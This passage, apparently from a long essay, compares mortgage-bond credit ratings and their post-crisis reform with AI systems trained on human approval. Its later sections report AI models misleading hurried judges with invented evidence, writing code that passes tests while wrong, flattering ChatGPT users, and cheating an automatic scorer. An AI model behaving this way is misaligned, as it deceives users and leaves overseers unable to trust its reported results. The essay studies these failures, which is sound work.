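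*Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) compared what the sellers of mortgage bonds had told investors about each loan with independent records. It found false information about the borrower's stake in the house in 7 to 14 percent of loans. In many cases the disclosures left out a second mortgage on the same house. These loans defaulted about 70 percent more often than similar loans, and the misstatements appeared in deals from all the reputable firms in the study. Investors did not get a discount on pools that contained more misstated loans. The errors probably entered after the lender had made the loan, which points to the banks that packaged the loans rather than the borrowers.

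A seller could also mislead investors about a deal while describing every loan correctly. In July 2010, Goldman Sachs paid $550 million to settle SEC charges over Abacus 2007-AC1, the synthetic CDO whose bets exceeded the original value of its bonds. Goldman acknowledged that its marketing materials should have disclosed that Paulson & Co. had helped choose the bonds and was betting against the deal.

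This kind of fraud exploited the same weakness as blind selection, since a false income or a hidden second mortgage raised a loan's value to the seller just as a real improvement would. Unlike blind selection, it involved someone who knew the information was false. But if about one loan in ten carried a false disclosure, most of the loans that went bad had no false disclosure of this kind.

### What the bonds finally lost

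By 2010, most AAA subprime bonds from the last boom years had junk ratings, and many people assumed that investors in them had lost most of their money. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) checked this in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, using payment records for 143,232 mortgage bonds, nearly all non-agency. They added up the losses through December 2013 on the bonds issued up to 2008.

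| Rating at issue | Share lost by end of 2013 | Amount lost ($ billion) | Amount issued ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 2.2% | 95 | 4,402 |
| AA | 33.1% | 87 | 264 |
| A | 38.8% | 56 | 145 |
| BBB | 46.9% | 48 | 102 |
| Below BBB | 52.6% | 28 | 53 |
| All bonds | 6.3% | 314 | 4,966 |

The AAA bonds lost 2.2 percent of their principal, or 2.3 percent in the two economists' summary. Subprime AAA bonds lost only 0.42 percent, while AAA bonds backed by Alt-A loans lost 6.5 percent. The average subprime deal had more than twice as much subordination below AAA as the average Alt-A deal.

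Ospina and Uhlig conclude that AAA mortgage bonds "did ok", by which they mean better than the usual story suggests. The bonds still did poorly for their grade. They lost 2.2 percent on average, which is about 400 times Moody's ten-year limit of 0.0055 percent for Aaa and closer to what a BBB bond should lose. AAA bonds issued before 2003 lost almost nothing, while those issued from 2006 to 2008 lost 4.8 percent.

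Ninety-three percent of the 2006 subprime AAA bonds fell to junk, yet subprime AAA bonds from 2006 to 2008 had lost only about 0.7 percent by the end of 2013. This is partly because S&P's measure calls for a junk grade on a bond that will probably lose 1 percent of its principal, even though its owner will get nearly everything back. The payment records also stop in 2013, and losses reach AAA bonds last. Ospina and Uhlig expect the final figure to be somewhat higher. The original grades had been too generous, but the downgrades of 2008 and 2009 still look too severe for many of these bonds. Investors who sold at panic prices lost far more than the table shows.

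AAA tranches of CDOs performed very differently. Ospina and Uhlig did not include CDOs in their study and do not dispute that CDOs lost heavily. Cordell, Huang and Williams estimated in 2012 that write-downs on ABS CDOs would reach $420 billion, or 65 percent of the $641 billion issued.

Both findings can be true because the CDOs owned the bonds in the lower rows of the table. BBB bonds issued between 2006 and 2008 lost about 71 percent of their principal. A $1 billion CDO that held only these bonds would lose $710 million. The tranches below AAA, which made up 25 percent of the CDO, would absorb the first $250 million. The other $460 million would fall on the $750 million of AAA bonds, which would lose 61 percent. An investor who held a AAA bond from the mortgage deal itself could have lost almost nothing in the same slump.

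Bonds rated AA, A and BBB together lost only $191 billion, less than half of the projected CDO write-downs. Synthetic CDOs account for much of the gap, because several of them could take losses on the same bond. CDOs that held pieces of other CDOs also recorded some losses a second time.

Ospina and Uhlig argue that losses of under $350 billion on mortgage bonds, less than 2.5 percent of annual US output, are hard to reconcile with a worldwide recession, and that improper ratings of RMBS may not have been a major cause. Their data show that AAA mortgage bonds were not mostly worthless, but do little to weaken the argument that the ratings did their worst damage when mortgage bonds were repackaged into CDOs that banks held with almost no capital behind them.

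### Did the insiders believe it too?

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), the Federal Reserve economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue that borrowers, lenders, banks and investors all believed house prices would not fall far, and made decisions that were reasonable if that was true. They reject the rival explanation that insiders knowingly passed bad loans to ignorant investors.

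Foote and his co-authors have good evidence against the view that insiders swindled investors. The firms closest to the mortgage market lost the most, which would be unlikely in a successful swindle. Investors could buy detailed data on the loans, and analysts understood what falling prices would do. In August 2005, Lehman Brothers' analysts forecast that subprime pools would lose about 17 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. The forecast was good, but they gave that scenario only a 5 percent chance. Foote and his co-authors also noticed that top-rated mortgage bonds held up while top-rated CDO tranches did not.

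The loss records support the view that house prices were important. Ospina and Uhlig compared bonds by the states where the houses stood, and found that each additional percentage point of price decline between 2006 and 2009 was associated with a further loss of 0.53 percent of principal. If prices fell 40 percent behind one bond and 10 percent behind another, the first would lose about an additional 16 percent of its principal. Gaming by the sellers would not have produced losses on this scale if house prices had been rising.

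But a belief that everyone shares should affect every deal in about the same way, so it cannot explain why some deals were more overrated than others at the same time. The agencies were too lenient on deals with weak paperwork, and S&P's upward adjustments were largest for the weakest CDOs. Ospina and Uhlig found that later bonds did worse even after accounting for house prices, and they cautiously accept that standards had fallen. A shared mistake also cannot explain an Aaa limit that Moody's did not disclose.

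It is likely that the mistaken belief about house prices determined how large the losses were and the gaming determined where they were concentrated. Even if the agencies had given the grades their own assumptions implied, they would still have rated too many mortgage bonds AAA in 2006, because they did not expect the slump. But the banks would have had less reason to gather the weakest bonds into CDOs, where a moderate error about house prices led to almost total losses.

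The two explanations also overlap, because commercial pressure affects which beliefs survive inside a firm. Froeba cited a Wall Street Journal report that one executive had quadrupled Moody's share of the mortgage bond business by dismissing or transferring nearly all the analysts in the group and hiring others willing to apply a new method. The new analysts may well have believed the method was right.

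## Ratings after the reforms, 2010 to 2026

The markets for subprime bonds and ABS CDOs closed in 2007 and 2008, but issuers kept paying agencies for ratings. Congress tried to change this arrangement in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American reform of financial regulation after the crisis. Manns (2013), in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform*, traces the Act's provisions on ratings to three camps. One wanted the government to stop requiring ratings, another wanted more disclosure and more private lawsuits, and a third wanted officials to regulate the agencies closely. Manns thinks these aims conflict, since the Act tries to make ratings less important but also treats the agencies as a regulated industry.

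### Taking ratings out of federal rules

The Act ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations. This addressed the capital relief that made banks want AAA bonds whether or not they trusted the grade. The SEC took ratings out of its net capital rule at the end of 2013. That year the banking regulators also replaced the 2001 table of risk weights with a formula. It starts from *K*, the share of capital a bank would need if it held the pool's loans itself, which rises when borrowers fall behind. For a tranche that begins at or above *K*, the formula is:

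Capital per dollar = p × K × (e^(−l ÷ (p × K)) − e^(−u ÷ (p × K))) ÷ (u − l)

Here *l* and *u* are the distances from *K* to the bottom and top of the tranche. The constant *p* is 0.5 for an ordinary securitization and 1.5 for one made of other securitizations, which therefore needs more capital. Even the safest tranche needs at least 1.6 cents of capital per dollar.

Suppose a pool holds home loans with a 50 percent weight, all with payments up to date, so that *K* is 4 percent. A BBB bond that takes losses between 4 and 8 percent of the pool needs 43 cents of capital per dollar, compared with 8 cents under the 2001 rule. A bank with $1 billion of these bonds would need $432 million. If it put them into a CDO and kept the top $800 million, it would need about $610 million, compared with $12.8 million under the old rule. The CDO's own *K* is 43.2 percent, and the bank must hold a full dollar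 of capital for each dollar of its tranche below that level. Banks therefore no longer save capital by turning BBB bonds into AAA ones.

The formula shares one weakness with the agencies' models. *K* rises only after borrowers miss payments, and in the housing boom missed payments began late. Two pools of similar loans get the same *K* even if only one of the lenders checked its borrowers carefully.

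### Oversight and liability

Dodd-Frank also created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC, which examines every registered agency each year. The Act requires agencies to "establish, maintain, enforce, and document" controls over how they follow their own methods, as quoted by A-Team Insight. This requirement was a response to conduct such as S&P's adjustments beyond its model and Moody's unpublished Aaa limit.

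The examinations found that the problem persisted. Carrier Management (2013) reported that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methodologies, and that four smaller ones had failed to separate analysts from the business side. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) described better procedures but more cases of agencies departing from their criteria. The early reports did not name the offending firms, so investors could not take their business elsewhere.

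Dodd-Frank tried to make agencies liable for bad ratings by repealing an SEC rule that had protected them from the liability accountants and other experts face when a prospectus quotes their work. The attempt failed within days. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and because the SEC required ratings in prospectuses for public asset-backed bonds, issuers could not sell new bonds of this kind. In July 2010 the SEC told Ford's finance arm that it could leave the ratings out, and it later extended this permission indefinitely. Manns calls the episode the agencies' "successful rebellion". The Justice Department had more success with an older law, a 1989 anti-fraud statute that nobody had used against a rating agency before. Its 2013 lawsuit led to the largest penalty, S&P's $1.375 billion settlement.

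Another provision, risk retention, targeted lenders and banks. It generally requires the sponsor of a securitization to keep 5 percent of the credit risk, which gives the sponsor a reason to check the loans. The requirement has exceptions for safer mortgages, and in 2018 a federal court exempted the managers of most CDOs backed by corporate loans. In August 2026 the SEC also exempted a large group of data-center securitizations, according to *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Trapanick and Carpenter, 2026).

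The European Union went further on paper. It began regulating agencies in 2009 and put them under a single supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in 2011. Since 2013, issuers of structured products have had to hire two agencies, and investors can sue an agency for intentional or grossly negligent breaches of the rules. Issuers of resecuritizations, which include ABS CDOs, must also change agencies after four years. But the EU banned most new resecuritizations in 2019, so the rotation rule covers a product that has almost disappeared. Before the crisis, a CDO's second rating often just matched the first, so the two-rating rule is also a weak safeguard.

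### Why issuers still pay

None of these measures changed who chooses and pays the agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to structured deals, but the final Act told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the resulting report, from December 2012, but no board followed.

Manns explains that a board would need a way to decide which agencies deserved the work, and that agencies would then adapt their methods to whatever measure it used and become more alike. This is Goodhart's law applied to the evaluators. If a board rewarded low default rates among AAA bonds, an agency could score well by giving almost no AAAs. If it rewarded stable grades, an agency could avoid downgrades. Judging accuracy directly would take years, because good AAA bonds rarely default. Assigning deals at random would avoid this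 problem and end ratings shopping, but an agency would then get the same amount of work however careless it was.

The obvious alternative is for investors to pay for ratings, as they did before the 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp found that this would remove the bias caused by issuers shopping for ratings but could make the market for information collapse. A rating is expensive to produce but almost free to copy. Suppose one costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $5,000 to each of 50 investors. It is worth $250,000 in total, but each investor would do better if the others paid and the grade leaked out. If only ten pay $5,000 each, the agency loses $50,000 and stops rating such bonds. Having issuers pay avoids this problem because an issuer wants everyone to see the grade.

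Other proposals in Manns's survey include charging investors a fee to fund an independent board, creating a state-run agency, paying agencies with the bonds they rate, and replacing ratings with the prices of credit default swaps. Swap prices would have given little warning in 2006, when synthetic CDOs kept the swaps cheap. Manns would break up the largest agencies and make it easier to sue them, though in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, more agencies would mean more ratings shopping.

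The market has stayed concentrated. S&P, Moody's and Fitch issued 96 percent of all ratings in the year to mid-2012, according to Inside Mortgage Finance, and they still account for about 95 percent of outstanding ratings.

### Ratings of corporate-loan CDOs

Some studies of bonds issued after 2008 find that rating agencies still behaved as they had before the crisis. *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* (Griffin and Nickerson, 2020) cites Flynn and Ghent, who found that new agencies gave higher ratings to commercial mortgage bonds between 2009 and 2014. It also cites Baghai and Becker, who found that S&P raised its ratings on some commercial mortgage bonds in 2012 to win back market share.

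The study examined 1,185 collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs of corporate loans, with $591 billion of debt. The Covid-19 pandemic provided a natural test because it damaged many borrowers at once. Between March and August 2020, S&P downgraded 30 percent of the loans it rated in these pools and Moody's downgraded 26 percent, yet each agency downgraded only about 2 percent of the tranches. Banks usually build CLOs with the largest tranche that can get a AAA rating, so the tranches should have had little cushion to absorb the loan downgrades.

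S&P did not downgrade any AAA tranches or issue warnings on them, although 8 percent no longer met its main modelling test, the scenario default rate. Griffin and Nickerson also calculated how many would have failed under other conditions.

| Assumption | AAA tranches failing S&P's test, August 2020 |
|---|---|
| As reported | 8% |
| CLO managers had not moved into shorter loans | 12.5% |
| S&P had not changed its criteria in 2019 | 13.4% |
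| CLO managers had not sold riskier loans | 17.25% |

Managers moved into shorter loans partly because both agencies' models assign a lower probability of default to short loans. But a manager who buys a three-year loan and replaces it with another when it matures takes about as much risk as one who buys a six-year loan from a similar borrower. The move into shorter loans resembles what banks did with mortgage pools. Selling risky loans may make a CLO safer, but Griffin and Nickerson point out that it usually costs the pool some principal or interest.

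The agencies had a reasonable defence, since a rating should not change with every shock. But Moody's had said in its own announcements that a 15 percent rise in the risk of the loans would lower 29.2 percent of Aaa tranches by a notch, and it downgraded none of the tranches this applied to. Griffin and Nickerson could not say why. Their data end in August 2020, and a tranche can fail a test without losing money, so the result is evidence of inconsistent ratings, not of another collapse. Griffin and Nickerson both consult on credit ratings for a firm that Griffin owns.

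### Private ratings and life insurers

The largest current dispute is about insurers. States regulate insurance, so Dodd-Frank's ban on ratings in federal rules does not bind them, and a life insurer's required capital still depends on the ratings of its bonds. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate, converts an agency's rating into its own designation, mostly automatically. More than 152,000 securities got their designations this way in 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026). The NAIC currently has no test for accepting an agency other than SEC registration, as Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne acknowledge in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026).

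Many of these grades are now private letter ratings, which the agency does not publish. Private ratings made up 42 percent of the securities filings that the NAIC reviewed in 2024, up from 25 percent the year before, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks* summarises a June 2026 study of 650 life insurers by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. The insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, when they made up 12.2 percent of the insurers' bonds. Three smaller agencies, KBRA, DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones, supplied about 86 percent of the private ratings.

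The Columbia study found that insurers were about twice as likely to write down a privately rated bond within a year as a publicly rated bond with the same grade. It estimated that private ratings understate risk by 2.5 to 3.3 notches. Correcting the ratings by even two notches would have required $4.5 billion more capital a year. But the study had not yet passed peer review, and The Royal Gazette reported that the loss rates, though higher than expected, were below 1 percent. The newspaper also noted that these were fairly good years for borrowers, so the data cannot show how the bonds would do in a slump.

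Drexler and Polacek (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago reached a similar figure from different evidence in *Market Knows Best*. They found that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth about three notches, but that much of it comes from how hard the bonds are to sell, not from hidden default risk. That would make the grades less wrong as forecasts of default, but it does not explain the extra write-downs in the Columbia study. Drexler and Polacek also found that insurers facing the largest increases under a proposed change in capital charges sharply increased their use of private ratings, apparently to lower their capital requirements.

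KBRA disputes the charge. Its reply, *Private Credit* (2026), argues that the evidence supports a narrower and economically more modest conclusion than the title of the Columbia study, *Rating Without Market Discipline*, suggests. In another release that month, KBRA reported that its private and public ratings had been almost equally stable, at 96.1 and 96 percent. Stability is poor evidence of accuracy, since AAA subprime ratings were very stable until mid-2007. KBRA has a better case against Fitch, which had accused smaller agencies of inflating ratings. KBRA pointed out that Fitch had relied on a withdrawn NAIC report that covered 109 of 8,152 privately rated securities. The International Center for Law & Economics found that insurers with more private credit were not financially weaker than others. But it tested this with the insurers' statements to regulators, in which an inflated rating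 would make a bond look safer than it is.

Drexler and Polacek describe a private letter rating as one that only the paying investor sees. A life insurer can gain from an inflated rating even when it pays for the rating itself, because it needs less capital if the grade is high. Egan-Jones (2026) argues that ratings have fewer conflicts when investors pay, which would hold for an investor who wanted only to know the risk. But having investors pay instead of issuers would not be enough to remove the conflict while capital requirements depend on ratings.

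The SEC bars a rating agency from rating securities for a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year, and in March 2026 it refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption. In August it rejected the firm's application to regain its registration for rating asset-backed and government securities, which the SEC had revoked 13 years earlier. The SEC found inaccurate information in the application, according to *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026). Egan-Jones can still rate companies and insurers, and the NAIC still accepts its ratings.

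The NAIC is moving slowly. In 2024 it gave its staff the power to challenge individual ratings from January 2026, but KBRA reported in June that the start had been delayed. Under the planned procedure, the staff can ask regulators to set a rating aside only if it differs from the staff's own assessment by at least three notches. Three notches is about the average error in the Columbia study, so many inflated ratings would stand. Before the end of 2026, the NAIC also hopes to adopt a process for vetting the agencies. Existing agencies would get provisional acceptance for three years if they met certain conditions. Some commenters object that only the SEC may regulate the agencies, and the official leading the work replies that the NAIC merely wants to be a better-informed user of ratings.

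The NAIC now considers more than the rating when it sets capital charges for CLOs. New charges for life insurers apply from the end of 2026. They add 11.77 percentage points for some tranches that have a designation equivalent to BBB- or lower and make up 4 percent or less of the deal, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). This targets the thinness that made the old BBB mortgage bonds so fragile, but it also creates a new cutoff, and a bank could avoid the charge by making the tranche 4.1 percent of the deal.

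## AI systems selected for approval, 2019 to 2026

A bank can meet the insurance regulators' new cutoff without making its bond noticeably safer. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argued that AI could make it far more common to meet a measured goal without achieving the real one, even if nobody planned it. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had helped develop the main method of training AI on human approval. He reasoned that machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure but helps less with goals they can't. A system might lower the number of reported crimes without preventing any, or become better at persuading people than at helping them find out what is true.

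Christiano's essay has a second scenario, in which AI systems seek power for themselves, but only the first resembles the ratings case. In the comments on the essay, he explained that he was imagining developers who try to make their systems safe, for example by training them to act in ways that would look acceptable on video. Things could still go badly wrong while the videos looked fine.

Carl Shulman replied there that such a halfway state wouldn't last, because people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to repair the damage. Christiano accepted that the period might be short, and his median forecast was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, another reader doubted that the scenario was likely enough to worry about. The mortgage market offers some support to each side, since its errors lasted for years without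 any conspiracy but were eventually exposed by defaults.

### How approval training works

A language model can produce many different answers to the same question, and developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make it favour the ones people like. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers collect human judgments of sample answers, train a second model to imitate those judgments, and adjust the first model to score well with the second. Developers need the second model, called the reward model, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

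The judgments are often comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, chosen so that the scores predict the picks through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 percent of the time.

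A developer can use the scores to train the language model through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the model unchanged, has it write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also choose among models, since they usually finish a project with several candidate versions and release the one that tests best. Besides a person or a model that imitates human judgment, the grader can be a set of automatic tests for computer code, or sometimes another language model for conversation.

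| Part | Mortgage ratings | Approval-trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An RMBS or a CDO | An answer, or a version of a model |
| Grader | The agency and its rating model | People who judge answers, and the reward model or test that stands in for them |
| Grade | A letter, such as AAA | A reward score, an approval rate or a place on a leaderboard |
| True quality | How much the bond goes on to lose | Whether the answer is correct and useful |

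The closest match between the two cases is between the reward model and the rating model. People fitted both to past cases, and both need little enough computation to run thousands of times on slightly different products. The AI case has an extra layer of possible error, because the reward model can misjudge what people would approve of, and people can approve of wrong answers.

Published comparisons of AI with rating agencies seem to focus on who should inspect AI companies. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy their services. They called the agencies' failure in 2008 a cautionary tale, because private regulators without strong oversight may compete by lowering their standards. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), on AI audits, cites Griffin and Tang's work on CDO assumptions, and *Who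 Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) also draws on research about rating agencies. Brundage and his co-authors (2026) compare the scrutiny of AI with that of company accounts. None of these works compares rating agencies with training on approval, in which the grader's verdict directly shapes the product.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

If a reward model copies human judgment imperfectly, raising its score should at some point stop helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then raised a proxy's score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, and scored the resulting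 answers with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* sampling, a simple formula fitted the curve:

Gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the model would normally give. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical distance that equals ln(n) − (n − 1) ÷ n for best-of-*n*. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The table illustrates this pattern with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

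| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Beyond 150, choosing from more answers makes the winning answer worse, and a developer who saw only the proxy score could not tell. Gao and his co-authors chose their formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a slower decline. More training data for the reward model reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

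Part of the gap between the two scores comes from luck, as it does when a bank shops for ratings. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus random noise, both follow the normal distribution, and both average zero. Then, for answers with a given proxy score:

Expected true score = proxy score × variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

If the true score and the noise have equal variance, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true score of 1. The proxy score is inflated, but a higher one still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that simple noise couldn't explain why the gold score fell. One likely reason is that heavy selection finds answers unlike any the reward model learned from. Rating models had the same problem with the subprime loans of 2006, which were unlike the loans those models were built on.

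Later work found the same curve in training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for the known tendency of longer answers to win did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. The study measured true quality by having another language model, GPT-4, judge the answers.

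*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper from September, points out that earlier work mostly took the reward model as given. It studies how far a developer can optimize a model with a given amount of preference data before quality suffers. Its stated aim is to develop accurate laws "eventually", so developers still have no dependable rule for when to stop.

Nobody in these experiments wanted worse answers. The method kept whatever scored best. The gold model was right by definition, so the experiment measured only the error in copying a judge and could not show what happens when the judge is wrong.

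### Approval of wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested the human judges. They used two tasks with known correct answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was right. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters, small even then, and had people judge the models' output on 250 questions per task before and after RLHF. The judges were 35 experienced readers hired online and 10 students who could program. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

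For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained to imitate careful judgments of similar answers and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare AI systems. For the programming task, students in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests available.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
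|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. After training, the models' arguments more often relied on invented or selective evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and some passed all of a judge's own tests but were still wrong.

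The programs resemble mortgage pools built to a published method, because only the features that the grader checked improved. The researchers had not told the models to mislead anyone. The reading task with Chatbot Arena votes is the clearest example of blind selection in AI, since it used a standard method and a widely accepted source of approval. The programming result is a little less natural because the researchers picked a narrow test, though it agreed with the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

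The judges also had only three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which is more than most people can read in that time. The study is therefore evidence about hurried graders, and it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if they had more time. But hurried graders are common. The credit rating agencies' monitoring teams were short of staff, and most people who rate an AI system's answers online are not paid to check them.

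The researchers tried an existing technique that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3 percent on a standard accuracy measure at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models trained for approval. Methods that look for deliberate deception may miss unintended errors.

### A flattering update

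Something similar happened in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users found that the new version praised them excessively and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI published an explanation on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

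The training was selection without intent, because OpenAI did not plan to make a model that flattered users and was embarrassed when it did. The decision to release the model is harder to classify. OpenAI resembled S&P in 2007 in preferring favourable scores to the doubts of its own experts, but it reversed the decision within days, and nothing suggests that it knew the product was bad. The reversal was quick because users can easily see flattery. They would complain less about wrong answers backed by convincing arguments, like those in the reading task.

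### Choosing the best version for the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is the AI industry's nearest equivalent to a published rating. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

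The researchers, many of whom work for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticise, tried the practice themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one small model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different candidates for a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

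LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was only statistical noise. This is true, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. But a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise, as an issuer does when it hides the harsher of two ratings.

The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two incompatible figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Both come from a simulation, and LMArena replied that the result depended entirely on how much Singh and colleagues had assumed the versions would differ. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6 percent of contests against an equally strong model. It added that the advantage shrinks to zero as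 new votes come in after release.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the dispute, distinguishes two ways a company can gain from testing many versions. The company may find a version that scored well by luck, which fresh votes will correct. It may also find a version that voters prefer, which the note treats as the benchmark working as intended. LMArena likewise holds that any large gain has to come from a substantially better model.

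LMArena's argument about luck is convincing. Its second point holds only if voters prefer better answers, and Wen and colleagues had trained a model on votes from LMArena's own site and got more approval with hardly any more correct answers. Their judges faced hard reading questions under time pressure, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test designed to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it gained little on other tasks. As LMArena pointed out, that test was judged by a language model rather than by human voters.

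A company also learns more about the grader by testing more versions. Running three versions at once raised the share of the site's requests that the researchers could collect from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Banks similarly learned about the agencies' standards by running the rating models themselves.

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test under them, and that it publishes scores only for released models. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed because this answer didn't address the main complaint, which was that a company can test dozens of versions, release one and leave the other scores unpublished. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

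A company that chooses among its finished versions knows that it is publishing the highest of several scores. This makes the practice closer to rating shopping than to blind selection, even if the company sincerely wants the best version, as a bank may have wanted a safer pool. Meta seems to have gone further with Maverick, a Llama 4 model that reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025. Users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public one. Tailoring a version for the grader is deliberate, whatever the company tells the public. In the mortgage market, this would have meant getting a rating for one pool and selling bonds backed by another.

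### When the product gets around the test

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, found that its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating, which means getting a pass from the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR did not regard its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust.

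Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person ten hours. It completes 45 honestly, passes 15 by cheating and fails the other 40. If the cheated tasks count as passes, its success rate is 60 percent and its time horizon is longer than ten hours. If they count as failures, the rate is 45 percent and the horizon is shorter than ten hours. If they are left out, the rate is 45 out of 85, or 53 percent. Each rule is defensible, because a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly.

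The developer need not have wanted the model to cheat, since training that rewards passing a test also rewards any cheating the test fails to catch. That selection requires no intent. But "selection without intent" is a worse description of a run in which the model looks for a way around the scorer than of a badly underwritten loan with a good credit score. The loan passed because of what its file left out, while the model passed because of what it did during the test. A tester who sees only the score can't tell which passes came from doing the work.

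## Where the comparison with AI does not hold

### Intent

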